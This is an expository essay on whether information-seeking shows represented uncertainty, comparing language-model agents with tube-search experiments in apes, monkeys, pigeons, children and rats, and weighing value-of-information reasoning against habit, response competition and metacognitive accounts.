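# Exploration and Information-Seeking by Language-Model Agents as Evidence of Represented Uncertainty

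## Background: uncertainty, the value of information and learned routines

In a well-known experiment on what animals know, an experimenter hides food in one of two opaque tubes and lets an ape pick one. On some trials the ape watches the food go in, and on others a screen blocks its view. Apes bend down to look into the tubes more often when a screen has blocked their view. They may be keeping track of what they don't know, or they may have learned a habit of looking that something about the screen triggers.

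A language model that can search the web raises the same problem. The model runs a search if a user asks who won yesterday's election, but answers at once if the user asks for the capital of France. A system with some internal record of which questions are still open would behave this way, but so would a system with a habit of searching whenever a question contains the word "yesterday".

### Language models and agents

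A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each word or piece of a word, the probability that it comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build such models in stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers shape how the model acts, either by showing it examples of good responses or by rewarding the model's own responses when people prefer them or an automatic check finds the answer right.

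A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line. At each step, the model writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model processes that text before writing the next action.

The weights normally stay fixed while the loop runs. If an agent presses a button and gets nothing, that result is added to the text it processes, which changes what the network computes next and can lead the agent to try another button. Researchers call this in-context learning. With the weights fixed, anything that tracks how open a question currently is must be in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes the text) or in the text itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and can write that they are not sure.

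The way models are trained is another reason to doubt that their searching reflects represented uncertainty. A developer can reward a model for searching on certain kinds of question, and the model may learn to search in response to their wording. Pre-training text also contains many descriptions of people looking things up when they are in doubt, so a model can learn to reproduce the appearance of doubt.

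### Uncertainty about the state of the world

The world state is the fact outside the agent that is in question, such as which tube holds the food or which flight a user wants. Uncertainty about it is standardly described with a probability distribution over the possible states. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) calls these probabilities credences. Each credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a possibility, and the credences for all the possibilities add up to 1. An ape that saw nothing should have credence 0.5 that the food is in each of the two tubes.

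Evidence changes the distribution by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the credence in each state by the probability of the evidence if that state were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone shakes the left tube, and that a tube rattles 80% of the time with food inside and 20% of the time without. A rattle gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the left tube and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the right, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. A second, independent rattle raises the credence in the left tube to about 0.94. Seeing the food in a tube raises the credence in that tube to 1. Entropy is a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, and so of how much uncertainty remains. It is 1 bit at 50–50, about 0.29 bits at 95–5, and 0 once the ape has seen the food.

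A system can be uncertain without representing its uncertainty. A weather vane that has rusted in place carries no information about the wind, and nothing in the vane indicates this. Represented uncertainty is an internal state that tracks how open a question about the world is, changes with evidence and guides action. A single quantity would be enough, without a literal list of probabilities, if it rose and fell with the spread of the distribution over possible answers and made the agent more or less likely to seek information.

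A language model's output probabilities are probabilities of words, so they don't by themselves show that the model represents uncertainty about the world. A model can give "sofa" and "couch" equal probability without being uncertain about what the object is, and it can put 99% on "The" as the first word of an answer when the rest of the answer is a guess.

### Three readings of a search

The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues, who studied how animals respond to uncertainty, allowed that either learned cues or metacognition, the representation of one's own mental states, might control an animal's responses. In a short reply, *Monitoring without metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2004) accused them of a false dichotomy. He pointed to a third possibility, real cognition that is not driven by cues and is entirely about the world.

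There are three possible explanations for why an agent looks into a tube or searches the web. The search may be a learned routine, tied to surface cues or habit, that runs whether or not the agent lacks the information. It may come from represented uncertainty, where something inside the agent registers that the food could be in either tube, and this causes it to look. Or it may come from metacognition, where the agent represents a fact about itself, that it does not know where the food is. Animal researchers still debate much the same options. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, describe selective searching as possible evidence of metacognition, but note that others explain it as a simple response to uncertainty or a familiar exploration routine.

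Represented uncertainty does not require metacognition, though ordinary speech conflates them ("she looked because she knew she didn't know"). Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue for distinguishing them. They point out that in human psychology metacognition means thought about thought, so a metacognitive process has to represent another mental process as well as control it. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not considered metacognitive. They then describe how a search could start without any such representation. A hungry bird that stores food searches its memory for a cache and fails to find one. The failure triggers a state whose content is a question, *where the food is*, and that state drives the bird to forage until it gets an answer. The question is about food and places, not the bird's own mind. Carruthers and Williams describe animals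 in this condition as "sensitive to salient forms of ignorance, but without representing ignorance".

The same holds for a probability distribution, since "the food is as likely to be in the left tube as in the right" is a claim about the tubes.

Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic adults did two tasks. One was modelled on tests that let monkeys decline a hard trial, and the other asked for explicit judgements of confidence. If both tasks drew on the same metacognitive ability, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other. The correlation was close to zero in both groups, and the autistic adults did worse only on the explicit judgements. Carruthers and Williams concede that people might have a separate metacognitive ability for each task, and the experiment tested declining trials, which differs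 from searching for information. The result still counts against the assumption that whatever makes a creature hesitate is an early form of knowing that one does not know.

Represented uncertainty, as defined above, is in one respect a stronger requirement than Carruthers and Williams need, because it includes degrees of uncertainty. On their account, a question can stay open until the agent forms a belief that answers it. But an agent needs degrees of uncertainty to judge whether gathering information is worth the effort.

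Work on AI often uses "metacognition" more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition for language models. Many papers apply the word to any model that reviews and revises its own output. Findings conflict on whether models have metacognition at all, partly because papers use the word differently. If it covers any monitoring and control of one's own information-gathering, then many cases of ordinary represented uncertainty count as metacognition by definition.

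### What a look is worth

Gathering information takes effort, so an agent has to decide whether to do it. The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do by getting the information before it chooses, minus what it spends to get it. Pettigrew traces the calculation to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson; Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good also arrived at it. The calculation compares the expected utility of the best option available now with the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying its worth in each possible state by the agent's credence in that state, then adding the results.

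Let the food be worth 1 and an empty tube 0, and let *p* be the ape's credence in its best guess. If the ape chooses at once, it can expect *p*. If it looks first, it pays a cost *c*, finds out where the food is and chooses correctly, which leaves it with 1 − *c*. So it should look only if 1 − *c* is greater than *p*, or in other words if

*c* < 1 − *p*.

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake that looking would prevent. An ape that didn't see where the food went has *p* = 0.5. If looking reduces the reward by 0.1, the ape gets 0.9 by looking first and 0.5 on average by guessing, so it should look. An ape that watched the food go in and is 95% sure it remembers where gets 0.9 by looking and 0.95 on average by choosing at once, so it should choose without looking.

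If the food is worth 3, the same calculation gives *c* < 3(1 − *p*), so even the ape that is 95% sure should look if *c* is 0.1. These calculations assume that the ape is indifferent to risk. For agents that are not, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the gain in expected utility from the most the agent should pay for the information. Pettigrew states the general theorem that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, free information never makes the expected result worse and very often makes it better.

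Information does not always improve a choice, because it helps only if it could change the choice. Suppose the ape is 80% sure of the left tube and can get a hint that is accurate 70% of the time. If the hint points to the other tube, the ape's credence in the left tube falls to about 0.63, and it should still choose left. The hint reduces the ape's uncertainty on average but has no value for this choice. An agent that searches whenever it is uncertain thus differs from one that searches only when the answer could change its choice.

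The formula also predicts how effort affects looking. If the effort of a look rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the ape that is 95% sure should look at the lower level but not at the higher one, while the ape that saw nothing should keep looking until the effort reaches 0.5. Effort should therefore reduce looking mainly when the agent already knows. A bare habit of looking after a screen would not depend on effort, and a general dislike of effort would reduce looking whether or not the animal knew.

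Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tried this with ten free-ranging monkeys. They used four tubes because the monkeys seldom looked when there were only two. The formula roughly predicts this, since a blind guess among four tubes is wrong three times in four, so a look prevents more mistakes than it would with two. They made looking harder by lowering the apparatus, so that the monkeys had to bend further. The share of trials with a look then fell from 56% to 29% when the monkeys had seen which tube held the food, and from 92% to 73% when they had not. The group therefore looked less in both cases, but five of the ten monkeys tended to look less only when they knew where the food was. Subias and colleagues take those five as evidence against a learned association. This evidence is weak, because it rests on around twenty trials per monkey in most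 conditions, and because a drop that is significant in one condition and not in the other does not establish a difference between the two. The group result does not refute represented uncertainty either, since an animal that weighed the effort of looking imperfectly would also look a bit less in both cases.

Engineers can build this calculation into an agent. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from asking a user a question against the burden on the user. In settings from medical diagnosis to flight booking, this method matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned rules. It is harder to know what to conclude when an agent behaves this way without being given the method.

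### Why behaviour fits more than one reading

Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, a review of how brains might handle uncertainty, describe two ways to reach the best action. An agent can compute a probability distribution over the hidden fact and then work out which action does best under it. But because the best action is a function of what the agent has observed, a system can also learn that function directly, without representing a distribution. For example, it could use a table with entries such as "if there is a screen and the tube is low, bend down" and "if there is no screen and the tube is low, choose at once". With enough entries, the table would reproduce every choice of the ape that computes credences, including how its choices change with the effort of looking. No record of behaviour in those same conditions can distinguish the two.

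Koblinger and colleagues think the table becomes unworkable in practice, and one of their main reasons is the difficulty of learning how to gather information. A system without a distribution has to learn each new way of looking from scratch. The feedback is very poor, because looking isn't itself rewarded and helps only indirectly in finding the food. An agent with a distribution can work out which look would leave it least uncertain or lead to the best choice.

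This argument appeals to simplicity, and its strength depends on how much experience the agent has had. It is fairly strong for an ape that meets the tubes for the first time, but weaker for a language model, whose training may have covered thousands of similar situations. A clever search in a familiar kind of task could still come from a very large table of learned responses. Experimenters get better evidence by changing what the agent gives up to search, the cue or the whole setting, and checking whether the agent still searches for the information it lacks.

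Inferring that an agent represents no uncertainty because it fails to search is no safer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put agents in simple grid worlds described in text. They used the agents' reports and internal representations to estimate what the agents had registered about the state of the world, then compared this with what the agents did. The agents had often registered the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour suggested. The researchers could not identify from their measurements what went wrong in each case, but an agent that leaves a box unopened when it should have looked inside may still have registered in its activations that it had not seen the contents.

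## Apes choosing between two tubes

The psychologists Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced the test with tubes and a screen in 2001, using three chimpanzees and three orangutans at the Yerkes primate centre in the United States. The two tubes lay on a platform outside the cage, low enough that observers could easily see and count each time an ape looked into them. The experimenter put a piece of orange in one tube, then pushed the platform up to the cage. The ape got the orange only if it touched that tube first.

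Each ape had 128 trials. In 32, it watched the food go in. In the other 96, a cardboard screen blocked its view, and the experimenter reached into both tubes so that sounds and movements would not reveal which one held the food. The platform came forward at once in half the trials and after five seconds in the rest.

Apes that had watched the food being hidden chose correctly in every trial. When a screen had blocked their view, they chose correctly in 66.7% of trials if the platform came at once and in 80.6% if they had to wait. They looked into the tubes more often when the screen had blocked their view, and also when they had to wait. Call and Carpenter thought that food within reach is hard to resist, and that the wait kept the apes from grabbing before they had looked. An ape that chose at once without looking may therefore have been impulsive rather than sure.

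In the trials with a screen, the apes were right 82.9% of the time if they looked and 45.1% if they did not, which is about what guessing would give. Cardboard blocked the view inside some tubes, and in a third of these trials it blocked both, so looking could not help. Even an ape that searched perfectly would have been right only about 83% of the time.

### When the apes stopped looking

Call and Carpenter also recorded what each ape saw before it stopped looking. They called a search efficient if the ape looked until it had found the food or had learned all it could, excessive if it kept looking after that, and insufficient if it stopped too early. About half of each ape's searches were efficient, but the apes erred in different ways. Chantek, an orangutan, chose after one look, regardless of what he had seen. Travis, a chimpanzee, and Solok, another orangutan, went on to the second tube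 whether the first was empty or had cardboard in it. Two of the six apes did not look regularly.

The most interesting trials are those in which an ape looked into one tube and found it empty, which meant the food had to be in the other. The apes chose the other tube without looking into it in 26.8% of these trials, and five of the six did so at least once. An animal following the rule "look until you see food" would have looked into the second tube every time. The apes usually did check the second tube, but this took very little effort.

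The second experiment used eleven chimpanzees and three tubes, none with cardboard inside. The chimpanzees were right in 97.2% of trials when they had watched the food being placed and 56.0% when they had not, compared with 33% for guessing. Three never looked into the tubes. The others often looked more than they needed to. When the first tube they looked into held the food, they looked again half of the time, and after finding two tubes empty, they chose the third without looking in only 13.9% of trials. One chimpanzee first looked on its 17th trial with the screen and another on its 25th. Call and Carpenter noted that looking appeared suddenly in some animals, without the gradual improvement of trial-and-error learning, but they could not tell whether this was insight or fast learning by association.

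Twelve children aged about two and a half did the same test with stickers. They nearly always stopped looking once they had found the sticker. But after finding two tubes empty, they chose the third without looking inside in only 4.6% of trials, less often than the chimpanzees did.

### Effort, sound, delay and better food

Apes that have watched the food go into a tube still look inside about a third of the time. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong?*, compared this to a traveller who packs a passport the night before and remembers where it is, but checks the bag again before leaving because checking is easy and a mistake would have serious consequences. If apes look for a similar reason, they should do so less often when looking takes more effort and more often when they have more to lose. Call tested this in three experiments with gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans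 at Leipzig Zoo.

To make looking harder, Call set the tubes at an angle, so that the apes had to bend down and sideways and strain to see in. Looking fell by 41% when the apes had watched the food go in and by 12% when they had not. Most of the looks they gave up were thus looks they did not need, which is what the value of information predicts. The medians for each species make the result less clear:

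| Median share of trials with a look | Watched, straight tubes | Watched, angled tubes | Not watched, straight tubes | Not watched, angled tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Chimpanzees | 58.3% | 25% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Bonobos | 62.5% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Chimpanzees and bonobos that had not watched already looked in nearly every trial, and their tendency to look was far stronger than a look required. If the angled tubes had made looking slightly less attractive regardless of what the apes knew, looking could therefore still have fallen much less in these trials than in those where the apes had watched. The gorillas seldom looked under any condition.

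In some trials with the screen, the experimenter shook each tube before the ape chose, and the food rattled in one of them. Seven of the sixteen apes had used such sounds to find food in an earlier study. These seven looked less often after the shaking, while the other nine looked as often as before. A habit of looking after a screen would not explain the difference, because the screen was present with and without the shaking. The noise alone would not explain it either, because both groups heard the same noise. This result is among the most informative in the study, though it rests on only seven animals.

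Call then varied how long the apes had to remember. Twenty-four apes watched the food go in and waited 5, 20, 60 or 120 seconds. In half of the trials, wooden blocks covered the openings and the apes had to choose from memory. Their accuracy fell as the wait grew longer. When they could look, they looked more often after longer waits, and average accuracy and average looking correlated at −0.99 across the four waits. This is the closest any of the tube experiments comes to varying uncertainty by degrees. Even after two minutes, the apes' first look went to the correct tube more often than chance, so they had not simply forgotten. But waiting may increase looking for reasons other than uncertainty. In the 2001 experiment, a five-second wait increased looking even though apes that had watched still chose perfectly after that wait.

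The last experiment varied the food. The apes looked more often for a grape than for a piece of orange or carrot, whether or not they had watched the food being hidden. They remembered the location of both foods equally well, so they were probably no less certain about the grape, but they had more to lose from a mistake. The frequency of looking is therefore not a direct measure of uncertainty.

### Monkeys tested once, and monkeys tested in the wild

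An animal tested dozens of times can learn during the experiment that looking into the tubes helps it find the food when a screen has hidden the baiting. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous metacognition in rhesus monkeys*, avoided this by testing each of 120 free-ranging macaques only once. For half of them, the experimenter laid two tubes on the ground in a V, leaving a gap at the tip from which a monkey could see into both. She then appeared to put a fruit into the far end of one tube, either in view of the monkey or behind a screen.

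According to Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too*, 27 of the 30 monkeys that had not seen where the fruit went first looked into the gap, compared with 13 of the 30 that had. Those that had not seen also took a few seconds longer to start. The other 60 monkeys faced a single tube with no opening in the middle, so going to the centre would tell them nothing. Fewer than a third went there, and Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* notes that they rarely did so even when they had not seen which end the fruit went into. So the monkeys were not just going to the middle whenever a screen had blocked their view.

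Testing each monkey only once rules out learning during the experiment, but not earlier learning. An adult macaque has spent years looking into holes and gaps for food, and may have learned to use an opening that shows two places at once. In their 2024 review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada judge that this experiment alone is not strong evidence of metacognition, because it has too few controls for other explanations.

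In their own experiment on wild Japanese macaques, Subias and colleagues used no screen. To hide the food's location, the experimenter passed the food from hand to hand and then put her fingers into all four tubes, leaving it in one. The monkeys looked in 82% of these trials and in 44% of the trials in which they had clearly seen the food go in. When they chose without looking, they were right about 25% of the time if the location had been hidden, which is chance with four tubes, and 99% of the time if they had seen the food go in. Without a screen, the monkeys could not use one as a cue to look, but they could still have used the hand movements, which differed between the two kinds of trial and took different amounts of time.

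When the monkeys had seen the food go in but looked anyway, they looked first into the correct tube 95% of the time, compared with 26% when they had not been able to see where it went. They seem to have been checking a location they remembered. Unlike some apes, they rarely concluded from three empty tubes that the food was in the fourth, and they nearly always looked into it before choosing it.

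Subias and colleagues set the height of the tubes separately for each monkey, so that each looked on some trials but not all. This reduced the problem that complicates Call's result on effort, and as a group the monkeys then skipped looks they needed as well as looks they didn't. Better food made no difference to the group. When looking was difficult, four of the ten monkeys tended to look more often for a peanut than for sweet potato or carrot, but the increase was statistically significant in only one, and two others looked significantly less. The researchers suggest that the monkeys may have wanted any food badly enough to ignore the difference. As a group, the macaques therefore did not show the combined sensitivity to effort and reward that Call found in apes.

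### Looking for the right piece of information

In all these experiments the animals had one way to look and were looking for food. Jordan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which chimpanzees and orangutans had to choose a tool to reach food. The apes peeked over a barrier more often when they had not already seen where the tools were, so apes look selectively for tools as well as food.

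Jordan and colleagues went further and tested whether capuchin monkeys at Edinburgh Zoo would look for the particular fact they lacked. Sixteen monkeys chose among four cups, only one of which both held food and had no lid. A monkey could stand up to see which cups had lids, or crouch to see through a transparent stand which cups held food. Sometimes none of the cups had a lid and the monkey needed to know only where the food was, and sometimes all the cups held food and it needed to know only which one was open. The monkeys saw the cups before the experimenter rearranged them behind a barrier, so they had a chance to work out what they would need to find out.

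The monkeys peeked more often when small covers hid the cups than when the cups were visible. But they did not crouch more when they needed to find the food or stand more when they needed to find the open cup. They chose correctly in 38% of the trials in which they peeked in the right direction and 34% of the trials in which they did not, a difference that was not significant. Two experiments with food in the upper or lower half of a cup gave similar results.

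Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect that they lack information but not which information. That would fit a single internal signal of how unsettled the situation is, which is enough for represented uncertainty. It would not fit a state about a specific question, such as *which cup is open*. The data are limited because each monkey had only four trials with covered cups in each arrangement. The monkeys' choices also give a reason to doubt the signal itself. If peeking in the right direction hardly improves a monkey's choice, the monkey may be peeking out of habit or failing to use what it sees.

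### Evidence that points both ways

An animal whose view is blocked by a screen might look simply because it has not seen something. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) instead created uncertainty by giving apes additional information. An ape saw two rewards through windows in two boxes and chose the box with the larger one. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second pair of windows. In some trials, lenses in the windows reversed the apparent sizes, so the reward that had looked larger now looked smaller. Before making its final choice, the ape could look in from the top and see the true sizes.

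Under Bayes' rule, two equally good pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions should cancel out and return the ape to 50–50, so another look is worthwhile. The eighteen apes looked more often when the two pieces of evidence conflicted than when they agreed. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

O'Madagain and colleagues also checked where the apes and children looked first, to test whether they were responding only to the second view. When the views conflicted, the apes and children were more likely to look first into the box that the second view had made less attractive. The researchers take this to mean that the participants were comparing their earlier belief with the new evidence. A simpler possible explanation is a habit of returning to their first choice, since they had already chosen that box. That habit would not explain why they looked more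 often when the views conflicted, but surprise at the changed sizes might.

In a second experiment, the conflicting information came from a partner. An ape saw food go into one box, then watched the partner, who could see inside, choose the other box. The apes did not clearly look more often after such a disagreement, whereas children of both ages did. The apes had not ignored their partners, since in a later test where they had no information of their own, they followed the partner's choice 63% of the time, more than chance.

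### Pigeons that would not look

Roberts and colleagues reported in 2009 that pigeons failed a simple test of this kind. The pigeons had to find the match for a sample image and could bring up the sample before choosing. They almost never did, even after several attempts to encourage them. Beran and Smith (2011) gave the test to eight rhesus macaques and seven capuchins, and all of them passed, often in their first session.

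The contrast is less clear than it seems, because seeing the sample delayed the food in the pigeons' version. As Zentall and Stagner pointed out in *Pigeons prefer conditional stimuli over their absence* (2010), the birds were choosing between getting food immediately about half of the time and getting it more often but after a delay. A pigeon that dislikes waiting enough should decline the sample even if it registers that it does not know the answer. When Zentall and Stagner made the delays equal, the pigeons strongly preferred a sample that showed which image was correct to one that did not, and *Do pigeons prefer information in the absence of differential reinforcement?* replicated the result.

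However, a preference for informative samples need not come from uncertainty. Roberts, McMillan and colleagues (2012) report that, unlike primates, pigeons, rats and dogs do not readily look for information, but they choose the informative option when forced to choose. The researchers suggest that these animals may be drawn to the informative signal because it has become associated with food.

Results for capuchins also vary with the test. Hampton (2019) describes them as much less likely than rhesus macaques to behave metacognitively in the same situations, although both species passed Beran and Smith's test. In an earlier tube experiment that Jordan and colleagues review, four of five capuchins looked every time, whether or not they had seen the food go in. Those monkeys had already had extensive training in searching the tubes, and may have learned to do so whenever the tubes were in front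 of them.

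## Rival explanations of why animals look first

The simplest explanation is that looking is a fixed habit, so the animal looks before it reaches, whatever it has already seen. Four of five capuchins behaved this way in the earlier tube experiment. Apes and macaques look much less often when they have watched the food go in, so habit can't fully explain their looking.

Other explanations do imply that an animal looks mostly when it lacks information, even though nothing inside it registers the lack. *The Information-Seeking Paradigm* (Marsh, 2019) reviews three of them. The animal may be foraging as usual, it may enjoy the sight of food, or it may look because it has no strong urge to do anything else. A fourth explanation is that it has learned to respond to a cue.

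### Foraging until food appears

On the foraging account, often called general search, an animal without food looks around until it sees some and then takes it. An ape that watched the food go into a tube has already seen it and so reaches for it, while an ape whose view was blocked searches.

This rule does not fit the apes that found the other tubes empty and then chose the last one without looking into it. It also does not explain why an ape would look into a tube when it has just watched the food go in, or why it would look less after hearing the food rattle.

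Animals also search for facts other than the location of food. Marsh describes two experiments in which apes needed a tool to reach food, and only one of the available tools had the right length or structure. The apes checked the tools more often when the experimenter had not already shown them these properties. In another experiment, language-trained chimpanzees had to name a hidden food to get it, so they needed to know what it was rather than where it was. They too looked more often when they didn't already know.

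Tu, Pani and Hampton had rhesus macaques classify pictures hidden under covers, which the monkeys could remove first. In one version, a single cover hid everything they needed to see. The monkeys kept removing covers until that one was gone, however many others came before it. They were looking for part of a picture, so a rule about food would not explain when they stopped.

General search explains monkeys' behavior better when they have to infer where the food is. In several experiments, researchers showed animals where the food was not, which was enough to work out where it was. Monkeys that had already shown they could find food this way still looked before choosing if they could. Only great apes have used such inferences to look less, and individual apes differed widely. Marsh asks whether monkeys know only what they have seen, while apes also know what they have inferred. But looking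 takes little effort and an inference can be wrong, so a monkey that had inferred the location but was only fairly sure of it would look too.

### Pleasure in seeing food

The psychologist Josef Perner suggested that the sight of food may be rewarding in itself. If so, an ape would look into a tube because it likes seeing food, much as people look into bakery windows.

If apes looked only because seeing food is pleasant, those that had watched the food go in should look about as often as those that had not. In fact, the apes that had watched look far less often. Pleasure could explain this gap only if it wore off very quickly after one glimpse, and it would not explain why an ape sometimes chooses a tube without having seen the food at all. Pleasure could still lead to some extra looks.

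### An animal with no urge to reach

Hampton's alternative, response competition, is harder to rule out. An ape that remembers where the food is has a strong urge to reach for it, and reaching leaves no time for anything else. Without that memory, no urge dominates, and the ape may do other things, including looking around. On this account, the ape's ignorance helps cause the look, but no internal state represents that ignorance.

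On this account, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and so reduce looking. But Call's apes looked more often when the food was a grape, even when they had watched it being hidden. According to Marsh, orangutans in a later experiment also looked more often when the food was better.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada, in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, still consider response competition a possible explanation of most tube experiments, and say it could work together with pleasure. The lack of an urge to reach would explain why apes look when they haven't seen where the food went, and the pleasure of seeing a grape would explain the extra looks when they have seen.

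Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the two responses from competing. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys could take or decline a memory test. They saw the test images while deciding, but the images did not respond to touch until a monkey had accepted the test. A monkey with a strong memory therefore could not skip the decision by quickly touching the right answer. Subias and colleagues list several experiments that separate the responses, in which apes, macaques and even capuchins still expressed confidence or doubt accurately. But declining a test is different from looking into a tube, so these results are only indirect evidence against response competition in the tube experiments.

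Marsh recommends offering animals several sources of information at once. Researchers did this with baboons that had to identify pictures. The baboons could press one button to see the harder picture again or another to see the easier one, and they chose the more helpful button. A baboon might press a button because it has no urge to answer, but that would not explain why it preferred the more helpful one.

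### Learned cues

An animal may have learned that looking brings a reward after a certain cue, such as a screen or the experimenter's hands moving over the tubes. If so, its looking should depend on the cue, whether or not it lacks information. It should also need practice before it looks selectively. Rosati and Santos's macaques had only one trial each, so they could have had this practice only before that trial.

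Some cues come from the animal's own behaviour. An ape that hesitates when it can't remember where the food is could learn to look whenever it hesitates. Keeping the screen the same on every trial would not rule this out. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes Hampton's conditions for counting a response as metacognitive. The response must improve the animal's performance and must not depend on response competition, cues in the environment or cues such as the animal's own hesitation.

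These conditions may be too strict. Subias and colleagues note that people might also rely on external cues when they judge what they know. A screen is good evidence that an animal has missed something, so an animal that represents its uncertainty should take account of it. A better test is whether the animal ignores the screen when it has missed nothing. For example, an experimenter could put up the screen after the animal has seen the food go in, and then leave the tubes alone. An animal that responds only to the screen would still look.

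### Questions about the food

Carruthers and Williams accept that apes and monkeys make flexible decisions and do not look out of habit. They deny only that the animals think about their own minds when they search.

People who looked into a tube before choosing would probably say that they didn't know where the food was and wanted to find out. This explanation includes a belief about one's own ignorance and a desire for knowledge, and people may be inclined to explain a monkey's behaviour in the same way. Carruthers and Williams think the explanation is wrong even for people. People are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings caused an action, and they easily construct an explanation afterwards. Someone may look because she is uncertain, and become aware of her uncertainty only when asked why she looked.

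Carruthers and Williams suggest that people, like their hungry bird, search because of a state whose content is a question. Philosophers call this a questioning attitude, and it motivates action much as fear does. Curiosity produces an urge to approach and look, just as fear produces an urge to run. It can also lead an animal to plan how to find out more.

Some of Carruthers and Williams's best evidence comes from human infants. Ten-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a solid wall later banged it on a surface. Those who had seen the toy seem to float in the air dropped it repeatedly. The infants were investigating the property that had surprised them. According to Carruthers and Williams, no one thinks infants of that age are capable of metacognition.

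Carruthers and Williams also point out that pigeons and monkeys will accept a smaller reward to learn a few seconds early whether it is coming. Knowing early does not make the reward any more likely. This evidence is weaker because it is open to the objection about signals associated with food that Roberts, McMillan and colleagues raise in *Information Seeking in Animals*.

A similar explanation covers monkeys that decline hard trials. A monkey can judge that a wrong answer is likely, and that it would then have to wait for the next trial, without thinking about its own mind. This account led to one successful prediction. In the usual test, where a guess between two options is right half the time, capuchins did not decline trials in a useful way, although macaques did. In 2012 Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. When Beran and colleagues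 later gave capuchins six options, so that a guess was right less than a fifth of the time, they began to decline the hard trials.

Carruthers and Williams have more trouble explaining why some animals fail to search. They suggest that capuchins do badly on tests of whether they look first because capuchins solve problems by quickly trying everything, and that pigeons may also have a different problem-solving style. These explanations may be right, but they make the theory harder to test, because it then allows an animal with a question either to look for the answer or not.

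Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment on people instead. Participants would search for information while rating their confidence in answers to another task. If searching relies on metacognition, rating confidence should interfere with the search more than another equally difficult task would. They predict that it would not.

Some philosophers still hold that curiosity is a desire to know. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, argues that it makes little sense to be curious why dogs bark without wanting to know why. Haziza limits curiosity to wanting knowledge for its own sake, so someone who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. An ape that looks into a tube to get food is in a similar position, so the right theory of curiosity may not identify the ape's mental state. The relevant dispute for the tube experiments is whether such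 a practical search requires a desire for knowledge or only a question about where the food is.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

Perner thinks that behaviour can't easily reveal metacognition, because being in a mental state is different from knowing that one is in it. An animal may respond well to its uncertainty without knowing that it is uncertain. The response-competition explanation requires only that the animal lack a memory. Perner's distinction does not separate this from represented uncertainty, because neither requires the animal to know anything about its own mind.

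Subias and colleagues suggest that studies of the brain could help. They cite experiments on monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. These monkeys' judgements about their own memory and perception did not always match what they remembered or perceived, and they sometimes knew the answer but behaved as if they did not. This suggests that in a healthy monkey, judging a memory involves more than having it.

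Proust defines metacognition as the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity, such as remembering or searching, and denies that it has to involve thought about thought. In what she and others call procedural metacognition, an animal does this through feelings. When the animal tries to remember something, an answer may come quickly or slowly and may compete with others. Features like these produce a feeling of confidence or doubt, which the animal can act on without having any concept of memory or knowledge.

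Proust draws much of her evidence from children who can't yet report their own uncertainty reliably. In one experiment, children aged three and a half learned which objects went with which animals. They then took a test and rated their confidence in their answers on a scale of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not. But they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence when they had answered correctly, so something in them tracked whether they were right.

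In another experiment, infants of 12 and 18 months watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay pointed to the box they wanted to search. The toy was in a hidden pocket that they couldn't reach, so researchers could measure how long they kept trying. Their persistence depended on both the delay and whether they had pointed to the correct box. Proust takes this as evidence against the simpler explanation that infants search longer when their memory is stronger. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and a stronger memory would make an infant both more likely to point to the correct box and more persistent.

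Kepecs and Mainen gave rats a mixture of odours and rewarded them several seconds after they correctly identified the dominant one. Rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they tended to do so when their choice was uncertain. Even for the same mixture, how long they were willing to wait differed between right and wrong choices. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps to evaluate choices, predicted whether a rat had chosen correctly.

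The rats behaved differently after smelling the same mixture, so they can't have been relying only on a learned link between that mixture and the reward. It is less clear that they were monitoring their own minds. A rat's sense of smell is noisy, so the same mixture may smell clearly of one odour on one trial and ambiguous on the next. The rat could wait longer when its evidence about the mixture strongly favours one odour, without monitoring its own mind. Either way, something in the rat tracked how likely its answer was to be right.

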